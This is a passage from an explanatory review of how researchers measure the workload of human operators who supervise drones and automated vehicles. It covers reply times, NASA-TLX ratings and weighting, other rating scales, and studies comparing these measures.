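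Practice is at least as good an explanation. Everyone did the two constant sessions on the first day and the two changing sessions on the second, when they already had more than half an hour of experience. Devlin and colleagues varied the order within each day and found no effect of order on the second day, but that comparison can't detect improvement from one day to the next. Gradual and sudden changes were both tested on the second day, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the differences between them were small. Accuracy on the primary task was slightly lower with gradual changes, and average response times did not differ significantly.

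In the low periods of the gradual session, participants were slower to spot targets than they had been in the constant low session the day before, although practice should have made them faster. These periods lasted only 20 seconds, and all but the first came straight after two minutes of high workload, so some effect of the busy period may have carried over. Participants did not slow down in this way in the sudden session, where the low periods lasted a minute. The evidence is thin, since the short periods add up to only 100 seconds per person, but it suggests that a slow response can reflect the workload a moment earlier.

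### Quick acceptance and slow completion

Remote assistance for automated vehicles is another job with built-in messages. The vehicle drives itself, but when it meets something it can't handle, it stops and sends a request to a control centre. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a prototype workstation and analysed data from 34 participants who had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job.

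In one scenario, the vehicle had stopped at a puddle and needed clearance to go on. In another, the participant had to set a path around a parked car, and in the third they had to choose a new route because a road was closed. Schrank and colleagues recorded reaction time, from the appearance of the request to the click that accepted it, and completion time, from that click to the solution.

To add mental load, the experimenters read out a digit every five seconds. In the easier version, 1-back, participants said whether each digit matched the one before. In the harder version, 2-back, they compared it with the digit two places earlier. The message is the primary task here, so the roles are the reverse of those in the missile experiment. The results are still relevant to embedded tasks because they show how mental load affects the first reaction to a message.

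Averaged over the three scenarios, the results were:

| Added task | Reaction time | Completion time | NASA-TLX rating (1–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 s | 43.5 s | 6.5 |
| 1-back | 6.2 s | 40.6 s | 8.7 |
| 2-back | 6.1 s | 47.4 s | 10.3 |

Schrank and colleagues conclude that added load slowed task completion but not the first reaction. The overall effect on completion time was significant, but in pairwise comparisons only the 1-back and 2-back conditions differed significantly from each other. Neither differed significantly from the condition with no added task.

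The trials without digits are a poor baseline because everyone did them first. Participants may have become faster with practice, which would hide some of the effect of the added load. The order of 1-back and 2-back was balanced, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy. Participants took 6.8 seconds longer to complete the task with the harder 2-back version and rated it as more demanding. Reaction time differed by only 0.15 seconds, and the confidence interval excludes a slowing of much more than half a second. This is a fairly clear case of dissociation, since completion times and ratings rose while reaction times changed little.

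Schrank and colleagues attribute this to how little thought it takes to accept a request. Accepting took the same click every time, whereas solving the problem required working memory, which the digits also occupied. The procedure probably helped too, because each trial contained one request, after 25 seconds of driving. Participants therefore had good reason to expect it, and they could fit a click between two digits.

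A fast "Accept" is weak evidence of spare capacity, because an operator with several vehicles could accept each request within seconds and still leave the passengers waiting. A fast "Roger" in chat is also weak evidence if operators can send it before they have read the message properly. Completion time includes these delays, but it also depends on how difficult the request is.

### What to record with each reply

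Suppose a drone operator's log shows a reply time of 60 seconds. When the message appeared, the operator was rerouting a drone. Finishing that took 14 seconds, and handling a second request took another 20. The operator opened the message 3 seconds later and spent 23 seconds reading it, finding the answer and typing. Only the 3 seconds resemble a reaction time in the DRT. The operator spent the first 34 seconds on other work, and much of the last 23 seconds depends on the question.

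To split a reply time in this way, the researcher needs to know when each primary task started and ended, and when the operator opened and answered each message. Messages that arrive when no request is open are especially useful because the operator has no queue to clear first. If replies to those messages are also slower with six drones than with four, and the question is no harder with six, watching six drones may be taking up capacity that a record of busy time would miss.

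The researcher should record the priority instructions and any points or prizes, then check what operators actually did, for example by measuring the share of messages they answered while a drone request was waiting. If that share is much higher with one display than with another, a difference in reply times may reflect a change of priorities. Software that delivers the messages can also affect reply times. Cummings proposes programs that hold messages back until the operator has a quiet moment. These might well reduce interruptions, but reply times counted from delivery would then come mostly from quiet moments, so the researcher would also need to know when each message was sent.

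The record should also include the content of each message, the number of drones on the screen and whether the answer was right, since a fast wrong answer may be a guess. The message's relevance matters because earlier office experiments that Cummings cites found messages about the current task less disruptive than irrelevant ones. The layout of the chat window matters too. Ockerman (2012) describes a 2006 study of chat in command and control that tested, among other additions, a separate window for all messages addressed to the user. Such a window could shorten reply times by making messages easier to find, without changing the user's spare capacity.

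Researchers need to count unanswered messages separately, because leaving them out can make an overloaded operator look fast, as with misses in the DRT. In the experiment by Devlin and colleagues, participants could answer a chat message only until the next one appeared, about 47 seconds later on average. An operator who left chat until last could easily run out of time for what would have been the slowest replies. If every message stays open for the same length of time, the researcher can rank the missed ones as slower than all the others and report the median without guessing how long the missing replies would have taken. With 12 answers to 19 messages, for example, the median is the tenth-fastest reply.

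## Operators' own ratings of workload

An operator may reply late to a chat message because they are overloaded or because they chose to attend to the drones first. The operator often knows which, so researchers also ask operators to rate their workload.

### The main scales

Operators usually fill in the NASA-TLX after a task or a session. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), drew on 16 experiments to select its six scales, each of which runs from 0 to 100:

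- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required
- physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and other bodily activity it required
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the operator felt
- performance: how successful the operator thinks they were, with 0 for good and 100 for poor
- effort: how hard the operator had to work to perform as they did
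- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the operator felt

Other scales produce a single number and are short enough to use during the work. With Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), which is common in air traffic control research, operators press one of five buttons whenever a prompt appears, typically every two minutes. The lowest button means they have too little to do, and the highest means they have far too much. At that rate, an hour's work gives 30 ratings, so the researcher can see when the workload rose.

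On the Bedford scale, which Roscoe developed with British test pilots, operators rate workload by how much spare capacity they had. They first answer up to three yes-or-no questions: whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without a reduction. The answers narrow the choice to a few of the scale's ten points. A rating of 3 means the operator had enough spare capacity for any additional task they would want to do, 6 means they had little attention left for additional tasks, and 10 means they had to abandon the task.

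Except at the extremes, a Bedford rating is partly a prediction. An operator who has just had a quiet hour with four drones has to guess how they would have coped with a fifth drone or a failed engine. Experienced operators can base that guess on similar situations they have faced, but beginners may not have faced any.

*A single-item assessment for remaining mental resources* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) proposes another one-number scale, the Gas Tank Questionnaire, on which people rate how much of their mental resources they have left. Because a fuel tank empties over time, operators' answers may partly reflect how tired they are. At the end of a long shift, an operator with nothing happening could rate the tank as nearly empty but still give a good Bedford rating.

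### Calculating a NASA-TLX score

In the original procedure, operators also compare the six scales in pairs. For each of the 15 possible pairs, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, so weights range from 0 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a drone operator gives these ratings and weights after a session:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
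|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 / 15 = 64.7. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average, called the raw TLX, which here is 290 / 6 = 48.3. Almost half of the gap between the two scores comes from physical demand, which hardly matters to someone at a screen but still gets a sixth of the weight in the plain average. Without it, the plain average would be 56.

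Whether ratings are weighted or simply averaged can decide which of two displays looks better. A new display might lower this operator's mental demand from 80 to 60 but raise physical demand from 10 to 35 because it needs more mouse work. The weighted score would then fall to 58.0, while the plain average would rise slightly to 49.2.

Both scores can be distorted by the performance scale, on which a high number means a poor result. If an operator who did very well mistakenly marks 90 instead of 10, the plain average rises by 13 points. In the dissertation *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers, and that the response format and the rounding of ratings changed the distribution of scores.

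### Are the weights worth keeping?

Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because the sources of workload differ between tasks and because people mean different things by "workload". In their validation study, six men did 13 kinds of task, and the weights differed between tasks in sensible ways. For example, mental demand was the main source of load in logical reasoning, and physical demand was the main source in controlling an unstable moving target. The weighted scores also varied less between people than a single overall rating did, and responded more clearly to changes in difficulty.

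This is weak evidence for the weights. A plain average of six ratings should also be steadier than a single rating, because random errors in the six partly cancel out. Weighting is justified only if the weighted score does better than the plain average of the same ratings.

The comparisons can also produce weights that operators don't intend. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, point out that anyone who makes all 15 comparisons consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the example. The most important scale then counts for a third of the score and the least important for nothing, even if the operator thinks the difference between them is small. Operators can give two scales equal weight only by contradicting themselves, for instance by ranking effort above time pressure, time pressure above frustration, and frustration above effort.

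Virtanen and colleagues calculated scores in several ways from ratings that fighter pilots gave after 715 simulated missions. The average score was 50.3 with the original weights, 43.0 with all scales weighted equally, and 47.0 with Swing, a method in which pilots gave 100 points to the most important scale and up to 100 to each of the others. Virtanen and colleagues prefer methods like Swing because pilots can express their views more accurately. That argument is reasonable, but the study had no independent measure of workload to show which score was most accurate.

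Weights seem to matter much less for ranking. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, found that a plain average of five scales, without physical demand, ranked missions in almost the same order as the Swing-weighted score of all six (rank correlation 0.97). Some of this agreement is inevitable because both scores come from the same ratings. The study probably reanalyzes the 2021 data, since the number of pilots and their flying hours are identical and the number of missions differs by only one.

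*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) found that the full procedure also added slightly to participants' workload compared with the short version, mainly because the comparisons frustrated them.

Researchers can probably drop the weights when ranking similar displays, provided they report all six ratings. A reader could then see that the new display in the example required less thinking but more mouse work. But weighted and plain scores need separate limits. With a single limit of 60, the drone operator's score would be too high under one formula and well below the limit under the other.

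### What ratings can detect

The best reason to use ratings for supervisors is that their work is mostly invisible, but they know how hard they had to try. Two operators may keep their drones on course equally well and click equally often, while one is comfortable and the other is barely coping. Their ratings might show a difference that would not appear in a log. The experiments with turbulence and faster memory items described earlier provide some support, since ratings changed in both while performance stayed about the same.

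Hart and Staveland add that operators who believe they have too much to do may drop tasks or hurry their responses even when the demands are low. Their ratings can then be a poor measure of the taskload but still help to explain what they did.

The validation study included a supervisory control task called POPCORN, in which the experimenters varied how fast task elements moved and how often new groups arrived. Between the easiest and hardest versions, the average workload rating rose from 47 to 73 and the average performance score fell from about 700 to 200. A designer could notice such a large drop in performance without a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that ratings can be used to detect trouble while a supervisor is still performing well.

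Ratings are also quick to collect. Hart and Staveland's participants needed less than a minute for the six ratings and at most two more minutes for the weights, and operators can do both after the work is over. However, two studies by Monfort and colleagues suggest that filling in the NASA-TLX itself increases workload and may harm performance, which would matter most when participants fill it in repeatedly between tasks.

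Giving ratings during the work interrupts it only briefly. If each ISA response takes three seconds, one every two minutes takes up 2.5 per cent of the operator's time, a fifth of what the DRT takes up. On a quiet shift, ISA prompts could still keep operators more alert than usual, as DRT signals can. At one every two minutes, ISA prompts would have come 5 to 15 times as often as the computer's own prompts in the four-hour drone study.

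### Memory and short peaks

An operator who fills in the NASA-TLX after an hour's work has to sum up the whole hour from memory. Hart and Staveland acknowledge that each moment's experience is fleeting, and that people can later use only what they happened to remember. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, add that brief peaks, or a workload that differs from what the person expected, can influence the rating too much.

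Suppose a drone operator's mental demand is 30 for 50 minutes and 90 for the 10 minutes after an engine fails. The average over the hour is 40, but an operator who mostly remembers the failure may rate the hour 75. Either figure could be useful, since 40 describes the whole hour and 75 is closer to the demand during its most dangerous part. However, the researcher doesn't know which kind the operator has given. Two displays could get the same rating even though one caused steady moderate load and the other a short period of high load.

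People's workload ratings can be consistent over time. When Hart and Staveland repeated a study after four weeks, the new ratings correlated at 0.83 with the old ones. However, the study used short laboratory tasks. Consistent ratings could also be inaccurate, because people who remember peaks in workload as higher than they were could exaggerate them in the same way both times.

A better solution is to ask operators sooner. The researcher can have them rate each phase of a session separately, or use ISA, which would produce about 25 low ratings and 5 high ones in this example. The last high rating would also show roughly when the operator recovered.

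### Differences between raters

People give very different ratings to the same task. In *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, Hardy and Hinkin (2022) had 32 adults with HIV, which can affect attention, keep a drifting target centred with a joystick. They did this task by itself, then while watching gauges, and finally while watching gauges and managing fuel. The average NASA-TLX score rose from 54 to 61 to 66. Within each condition, the standard deviation between people was 17 to 19 points, so two people doing the same tasks typically differed by more than the 12 points that the extra tasks added to the average.

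Some of those differences may have been real, since the same task can take up more of one person's capacity than of another's. Others probably came from people using the scale differently. A researcher can't separate the two from the ratings alone. If two separate groups of 20 people each try one display, their average ratings would have to differ by about 12 points to reach statistical significance.

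Because people use rating scales differently, studies usually have everyone try every condition and compare each person's ratings with their own. If one operator rates the old and new displays 70 and 60, and another rates them 40 and 30, both find the new display 10 points easier. Hart and Staveland found that people ranked tasks quite consistently even when their absolute ratings differed widely. However, the order of conditions can affect these comparisons. Hardy and Hinkin's participants met the conditions in order of difficulty during a session of about 90 minutes, so tiredness may have contributed to the rise in their ratings.

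Hart and Staveland also suggest giving everyone a reference task, such as a standard ten minutes with two drones, to anchor their ratings. Similarly, Matthews and colleagues propose correcting each person's ratings for how they rate a trivially easy task, much as researchers correct heart rate for its resting level. They say researchers rarely correct ratings this way.

None of these remedies produces a universal limit above which an operator is overloaded. Even the medium affects the ratings. In one of Hart and Staveland's studies, ratings averaged 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, although the two methods ranked the tasks almost identically.

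### Demand, effort and perceived success

An operator who rates their workload as high may mean that the task was hard, that they tried hard, or that it went badly. Hart and Staveland therefore gave each of these its own scale. Operators may still confuse them, and the total score combines them anyway.

Effort depends on the operator's choices as well as on the task. Matthews and colleagues describe a 2018 driving-simulator study by Melman and others in which participants drove considerably faster in wider lanes but rated their effort lower. Driving faster should take more effort, so the ratings may have reflected how easy the road looked rather than how much work the drivers did.

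People's ratings of their own performance can be just as misleading. In Hardy and Hinkin's experiment, average tracking error more than doubled from the first condition to the last, but participants' ratings of their own performance stayed between 46 and 47. They may reasonably have judged themselves more leniently because the task was harder. Hardy and Hinkin also discuss reduced insight into one's own abilities, so the result may not apply to healthy operators.

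Matthews and colleagues argue that a workload rating is largely a judgement about oneself. A worker may be reluctant to report a low workload because it sounds like slacking, or may report a high one in the hope of getting help. This is a bigger problem at work than in a laboratory. Drone operators, for example, have a reason to rate four drones as demanding if they expect their ratings to determine how many drones they are assigned.

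The separate scales let a researcher see whether a change in rated workload came from demand, effort or frustration. But they don't distinguish between the mental resources in Wickens's account, so they are little help in deciding whether to replace written messages with speech.

### One quantity or six?

A single score is easiest to interpret if the six ratings all reflect one underlying quantity. McKendrick and Cherry questioned this in 2018. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, note that factor analyses suggest the scale may not be a good measure of one thing. Such analyses look for ratings that rise and fall together. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an assessment of the scale for research on human-robot interaction, notes that the original publication did not include this kind of test.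 Helton, Jackson and colleagues replaced the frustration and performance ratings with ratings of emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance.

Mansikka and Virtanen found two groups of ratings when they analysed the fighter missions. Mental demand, time pressure and frustration formed one group, effort and performance formed the other, and physical demand fitted poorly with both. The make-up of the groups is uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree about the averages. The text lists mental demand and effort as the highest ratings, but the table lists frustration as the highest and effort as the second lowest. If the labels for effort and frustration were swapped, effort would belong with mental demand and time pressure, and frustration with poor performance, which would make more sense. Either way, the ratings appear to measure at least two quantities.

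In 2006, Sandra Hart, who co-developed the scale, reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed it. According to MeasuringU, she acknowledged that the ratings correlate with each other and thought they measured aspects of one underlying thing.

The factor analyses are a weaker objection to the total score if the six ratings describe causes of workload rather than symptoms of it. Rent, food and transport all contribute to the cost of living, and their sum is useful even if they don't rise together. Matthews and colleagues suggest that mental demand could be either a cause of workload or part of the experience. If the ratings are causes, the total can still be meaningful, but it then depends on which causes the researcher includes, and the choice of weights matters more.

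*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether the ratings can be combined into one number. Averaging assumes that a step from 20 to 30 means as much as one from 80 to 90. Suppose one operator rates two scales 20 and 80, and another rates both 55. The averages are 50 and 55, so the second operator seems to have the higher workload. But if people are reluctant to use the top of the scale, and a rating of 80 stands for 100, the first operator's average is 60 and the order reverses. Small differences between averages therefore deserve caution, especially when the individual ratings moved in opposite directions.

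De Winter's *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) avoids the dispute by treating workload scores as practical tools for prediction, without claiming that they reflect something real. On this view, a score is useful if it predicts errors or other outcomes that matter.

The evidence that ratings predict performance is mixed. Matthews and colleagues report an experiment in which 150 people carried out a surveillance mission with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Overall NASA-TLX scores correlated at −0.23 with how well people noticed changes, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between them, and at −0.02 with how well they identified threats. Ratings may better predict when a given person will have trouble. These correlations concern ordinary performance, whereas a measure of spare capacity should predict how people cope with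 an unexpected failure.

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (human-computer interaction), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) used ordinary computer tasks to compare the NASA-TLX with a questionnaire based on Wickens's separate resources. They found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the differences that matter to designers. The tasks did not involve supervising automation, but a designer comparing two similar drone displays has much the same problem of detecting small differences.

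### When watching is hard work

Ratings of vigilance tasks are the best evidence that people can find a job demanding while doing very little. Participants watch for rare signals, often for half an hour or more, and respond only to those. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued against the older view that these tasks are merely dull, citing as part of their evidence that people rate them as demanding on the NASA-TLX. Utilisation based on button presses would be close to zero for the same tasks.

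Matthews and colleagues report three vigilance experiments with a total of 630 participants. People who reported more effort were somewhat better at telling signals from other events, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.32. A high effort rating from someone on a quiet watch may therefore be a sign of good performance. People who rated their own performance as poor tended to do worse, with correlations of −0.37 to −0.45. Ratings of high effort and poor performance both raise the NASA-TLX total, so their opposite links with actual performance partly cancel out. The total correlated weakly with performance in two of the experiments (−0.12 and −0.01) and more strongly in the third (−0.31).

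These results don't mean that every quiet supervisory job is demanding. Laboratory participants have to keep watching because a signal could come at any moment, and they usually have nothing else to do. Participants in the four-hour drone study had plenty of distractions and often gave in to them. Operators who have largely stopped watching could honestly report low mental demand and little effort.

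An operator may give a low rating because watching is easy or because they have stopped watching. Both kinds of operator might report plenty of spare capacity on the Bedford scale, but only the one who is still watching is likely to notice a failing engine quickly. On the ISA scale, operators can press the lowest button to report that they have too little to do. Researchers can also ask how closely operators are following the drones, preferably during the shift, because people whose attention has wandered may not remember afterwards how long it lasted.

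## Studies that take several measures from the same operators

Researchers can learn more about an ambiguous rating by also timing the operator's responses and recording their activity. For example, slow responses to an added signal make it less likely that an operator who reports a low workload was simply relaxed and ready. Taking several measures also shows how often they conflict, and sometimes why.

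### Scheduling several unmanned vehicles

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested operators who supervised a network of different unmanned vehicles. The computer proposed new plans at one of three rates, and the operators decided when to consider them. Cummings and colleagues conclude that rapid replanning can cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse.

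Utilisation is weak evidence that the extra plans took up operators' mental capacity, because simulators of this kind count time spent comparing plans as busy time. Operators who look at more plans therefore have higher utilisation almost by definition. Slower responses to a secondary task or higher workload ratings would be better evidence.

As in Hart's four-hour study, some operators also added to their own workload, here by ignoring the computer's prompts and replanning rapidly on their own initiative. This kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

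Clare planned a direct comparison of all three measures in a 2010 MIT thesis, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*. Thirty people searched for and tracked targets with four simulated vehicles. Some could change the planning software's goals, such as how much weight it gave to searching, while others had fixed goals. Clare recorded utilisation, performance on a secondary task and ratings on a five-point scale, and expected all three to show a lower workload for people who could change the goals.

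Taking all three measures made sense because the tool could reduce busy time without reducing workload. Operators who can change the planner's goals should need fewer attempts to get a plan they like, so they would be busy for less time. But they also have to decide which goals matter most, and may do so without clicking on anything. If utilisation fell while reaction times and ratings stayed the same, the tool would have replaced activity on screen with thinking that utilisation doesn't measure.

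Each participant used only one version of the software, so differences in how people use a rating scale could easily hide a small benefit. Clare concluded that adjustable goals could be useful but that their effect on performance and workload needed more research.

### Predicting reaction times from events and actions

If a computer could predict an operator's reaction times from recent events on the screen, it could estimate spare capacity without interrupting the operator with a secondary task. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, using the detection response task (DRT) as the standard for judging the predictions.

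Forty-six people kept 3, 5 or 7 simulated UAVs fuelled during 21 two-minute blocks on each of two days. Fuel fell by 5 per cent of a tank every second, and participants could refuel a UAV only once it was below 25 per cent, so they had five seconds before it crashed. They had to hover the mouse over a UAV to see its fuel level. Throughout, they pressed a foot pedal whenever a device on the shoulder vibrated, so the mouse hand was never needed for both tasks.

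Participants responded more slowly and missed more signals when they had more UAVs. They responded faster on the second day, by 5.4 per cent with three UAVs and 3.7 per cent with five or seven. Over whole blocks, the DRT therefore changed with taskload and practice as expected.

Boehm and colleagues then recorded whether, in the 3 to 5 seconds before each signal, the participant had checked a UAV's fuel at the right time or too early, refuelled successfully, tried to refuel too early, or let a UAV crash. Responses were slower after all five events. But once the model included the number of UAVs and how long the session had lasted, adding the events improved its predictions only slightly. They tested each model on people whose data they had not used to fit it, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by chance.

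Three more detailed predictors did better. Two were the number of well-timed fuel checks and the number of premature refuelling attempts in the last three seconds. The third was an average fuel level that gave more weight to UAVs with little fuel:

weighted fuel = (average of each fuel level to the power ¼)⁴

If three UAVs each have 50 per cent of their fuel, the weighted average is 50 per cent. If they have 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the plain average is still 50 per cent, but the weighted average is about 39 per cent because the UAV that is close to crashing gets more weight.

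Boehm and colleagues report that responses slowed by 40 to 60 ms when weighted fuel was one standard deviation lower or either count was one standard deviation higher. Going from three UAVs to five had a similar effect, about 45 ms. These figures come from a model of the logarithm of reaction time, so their relative sizes are probably more reliable than the milliseconds. They suggest that spare capacity can change considerably within seconds, which an hourly average would miss.

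These results are weaker evidence that a record of activity can replace the DRT. Weighted fuel measures the state of the vehicles, not the operator's activity, and Boehm and colleagues did not test utilisation. They report how the models ranked, which does not show the typical error in a prediction for one operator. They interpret frequent fuel checks as a sign that participants had lost track of the fuel levels. But the useful count included only well-timed checks, so a high count may just mean that several UAVs needed fuel at once.

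None of the events or more detailed predictors helped predict missed signals. This is a serious gap, because misses may show the worst moments of overload. Before fitting the models, the researchers also excluded seven people on the first day and five on the second who had missed more than 45 per cent of signals at two or more levels of difficulty. These people may have had the least spare capacity, or they may have followed most strictly the instruction to put the UAVs first.

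The detailed predictors were also much better than simple events at predicting crashes in the five seconds after a signal. Much of this advantage comes from arithmetic that requires no information about the operator's mental state, since any UAV with less than 25 per cent fuel would crash within five seconds unless someone refuelled it.

The job was also much busier than most supervisory work. A drone operator who gets one request every ten minutes produces almost no events to base a prediction on, and may do the hardest thinking between requests.

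### Predicting ratings from operators' actions

In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, a NASA study carried out during the COVID-19 pandemic, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried to predict ratings instead. They analysed data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. In four trials of about 15 minutes, parts of the airspace closed and the pilots had to reroute two or four drones at a time. The pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after each trial.

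The predictors included how quickly a pilot began to respond, how long it took to send the first new route, and how many changes the pilot sent. The models classified each rating as above the median or not, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best model was right 76 per cent of the time for effort, 75 per cent for mental demand, 66 per cent for time pressure and 64 per cent for frustration. The time to send the first route was a predictor in all four.

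These figures are probably too optimistic. Chandarana and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of seven predictors with each of nine ways of dividing the data, and reported the best of the 1,143 results for each rating. With only ten pilots, some combinations would do well by luck. The random division may also have put trials from the same pilot in both the training and test data, so a model could partly have learned that a particular pilot was slow and gave high ratings.

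Because of the pandemic, the pilots gave spoken instructions to a researcher who operated the controls, so the times also include the researcher's responses. Even so, the results suggest that response times and ratings are somewhat related, but don't show that a designer could work out one from the other.

### When people do better but find the work harder

Ratings can also go up when performance improves. Yeh (1986), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, uses the word dissociation only when people perform better on one version of a task but rate it as harder. For example, drone operators might find 90 per cent of targets with display A and 80 per cent with display B, but give A a workload rating of 70 and B a rating of 55. A designer would then choose A based on targets found, but B based on ratings.

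Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, propose a theory of why performance and workload ratings can disagree. In their theory, performance depends on how much mental capacity people invest, how efficiently they use it, and how much their tasks compete for the same resources. Ratings rise when people invest more capacity and when the work demands more of their working memory. Investment is the only factor that affects both, and it improves performance while making the work feel harder.

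A prize for finding targets could produce a dissociation even if the drones and the display stayed the same. Operators would try harder, find more targets and report a higher workload. A designer comparing them with a group that had no prize might wrongly conclude that the prize group had a more difficult job.

In an earlier report for NASA, however, Yeh and Wickens found that ratings were less sensitive than performance to differences in how much two tasks competed. For example, operators searching a video might miss more targets when they read messages instead of hearing them, yet give similar ratings.

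They also found dissociation between ratings and performance when they raised the demands on perception and thinking by adding concurrent tasks or more elements to a display. Each extra drone also adds something to a supervisor's screen, so an operator could report a higher workload with six drones than with four and still perform as well or better, especially if automation does most of the flying. But the experiments compared ratings with performance on the tasks being rated, so they don't show which of the two would better predict how an operator copes with a failed engine.

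The measures often agree. In *Dissociations among measures of mental workload*, Casper had 18 people do easy and difficult versions of a double task in which they judged the lengths of lines. Ratings, accuracy and reaction time all responded to the difficulty. Most reasonable measures should respond when a task becomes clearly harder and nothing else changes. They are more likely to disagree when people also change how hard they try, or when the work shifts from one kind of demand to another.

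### Why measures can respond to load but correlate weakly

Matthews and other colleagues reported in 2015 that workload measures can each respond to changes in load and yet correlate only weakly with one another. This sounds contradictory, but an invented example with three operators shows how it can happen:

| Operator | Rating, two drones | Rating, six drones | Reaction time, two drones | Reaction time, six drones |
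|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 600 ms | 700 ms |
| B | 45 | 65 | 500 ms | 600 ms |
| C | 60 | 80 | 400 ms | 500 ms |

Adding four drones raises every operator's workload rating by 20 points and reaction time by 100 ms, so both measures are sensitive to load. But within each condition, the operator with the highest rating has the fastest reactions, and the correlation between the two measures across operators is −1. A researcher can use either measure to compare two drones with six, but can't use either to decide which operator has the most spare capacity.

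Real data are less tidy, and there are three main explanations for weak correlations. The first is measurement noise. Random errors limit how strongly two measures can correlate, even if both reflect exactly the same thing:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Hart and Staveland found 0.83 for ratings repeated after four weeks. If average reaction times had a reliability of 0.6, the highest expected correlation between ratings and reaction times would be √(0.83 × 0.6), or about 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.7, and one of 0.1 to only 0.14. Noise can therefore make a strong correlation look moderate, but it is rarely the reason that an observed correlation is close to zero.

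The correction for unreliability does not remove consistent errors. An operator who always gives high ratings has reliable ratings, but that habit still weakens the correlation between ratings and reaction times across operators. Comparing changes within each operator avoids this problem. In the example, every operator's rating and reaction time rise together.

Measures can also disagree because they cover different periods. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, tested a system that took over tasks or switched between speech and screens based on its estimate of the operator's workload. Ten people worked without this help and eight with it. Each 52.5-minute session had seven equal periods, which varied between underload, normal load and overload.

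Participants gave ratings near the end of each period, on a scale from 6 to 30. In the overload periods, the ratings averaged 18.7 without help and 15.2 with it, a significant difference. The NASA-TLX at the end of the session showed no benefit, with averages of 60.0 and 60.2.

Much of this discrepancy disappears when both sets of ratings cover the same time. Only three of the seven periods were overload periods, and the help made no significant difference in the others. Averaged over all seven, the ratings during the session were about 14.5 without help and 13.1 with it, a gap of 6 per cent of the scale, equivalent to about 6 points on the NASA-TLX. With so few people, a difference twice that size could go undetected in the NASA-TLX comparison.

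The significant result is also less certain than it looks. The reported test statistic is too large for a comparison with one value per person, so Heard and colleagues must have treated several ratings from the same person as independent. Participants who had help may also have used the scale differently from those who didn't.

The third explanation is that workload has several parts, such as effort, time pressure and competition between tasks, which can change separately. Measures that reflect these parts to different degrees would then disagree even when they are precise and cover the same minutes. The work by Wickens and Yeh is the best evidence here for this explanation, because their theory predicts the direction of the disagreements. Noise would scatter the results rather than repeatedly make the version with better performance feel harder.

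All three explanations probably apply to most studies, and a researcher can check them in order. Repeating each measurement shows how much noise there is. Averaging reaction times over the period that a rating covers removes differences in time scale. If the measures still disagree, and disagree again in a second group of people, they probably measure different things.

### Brain activity and gaze as further checks

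Physiological measures can provide a further check because operators can't easily control them and don't have to stop working while they are taken, though they are not necessarily more sensitive. Boehm and colleagues summarise a comparison by Strayer and others, who gave drivers extra tasks of varying difficulty in a simulator and on real roads. They collected NASA-TLX ratings and DRT responses, and recorded the brain's response to the DRT signals.

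All three measures varied with task difficulty, with effect sizes of 0.95 for ratings, 0.76 for the DRT and 0.33 for the brain recordings. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of variation due to the tasks once other known influences are set aside. Boehm and colleagues call the difference between ratings and the DRT marginal. It looks larger as a ratio of explained to unexplained variation, which is 19 to 1 for ratings and about 3 to 1 for the DRT. However, the effect for ratings may be inflated because drivers could tell which tasks were meant to be difficult.

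Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, compared several measures in a job closer to supervisory control. Five aerospace students directed drones that searched for wildfires. The mission had three ten-minute phases, and the number of drones rose from three at the start to more than six by the end. Afterwards, the students rated their workload in each phase.

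During the mission, the researchers recorded four things:

- mouse clicks, counted over two-minute intervals
- a backlog score, which counted problems such as low fuel, poor communication or a drone with no sensor switched on
- an index of brain activity, which divided the strength of slow theta waves towards the front and centre of the head by that of alpha waves at the back
- gaze entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next look is

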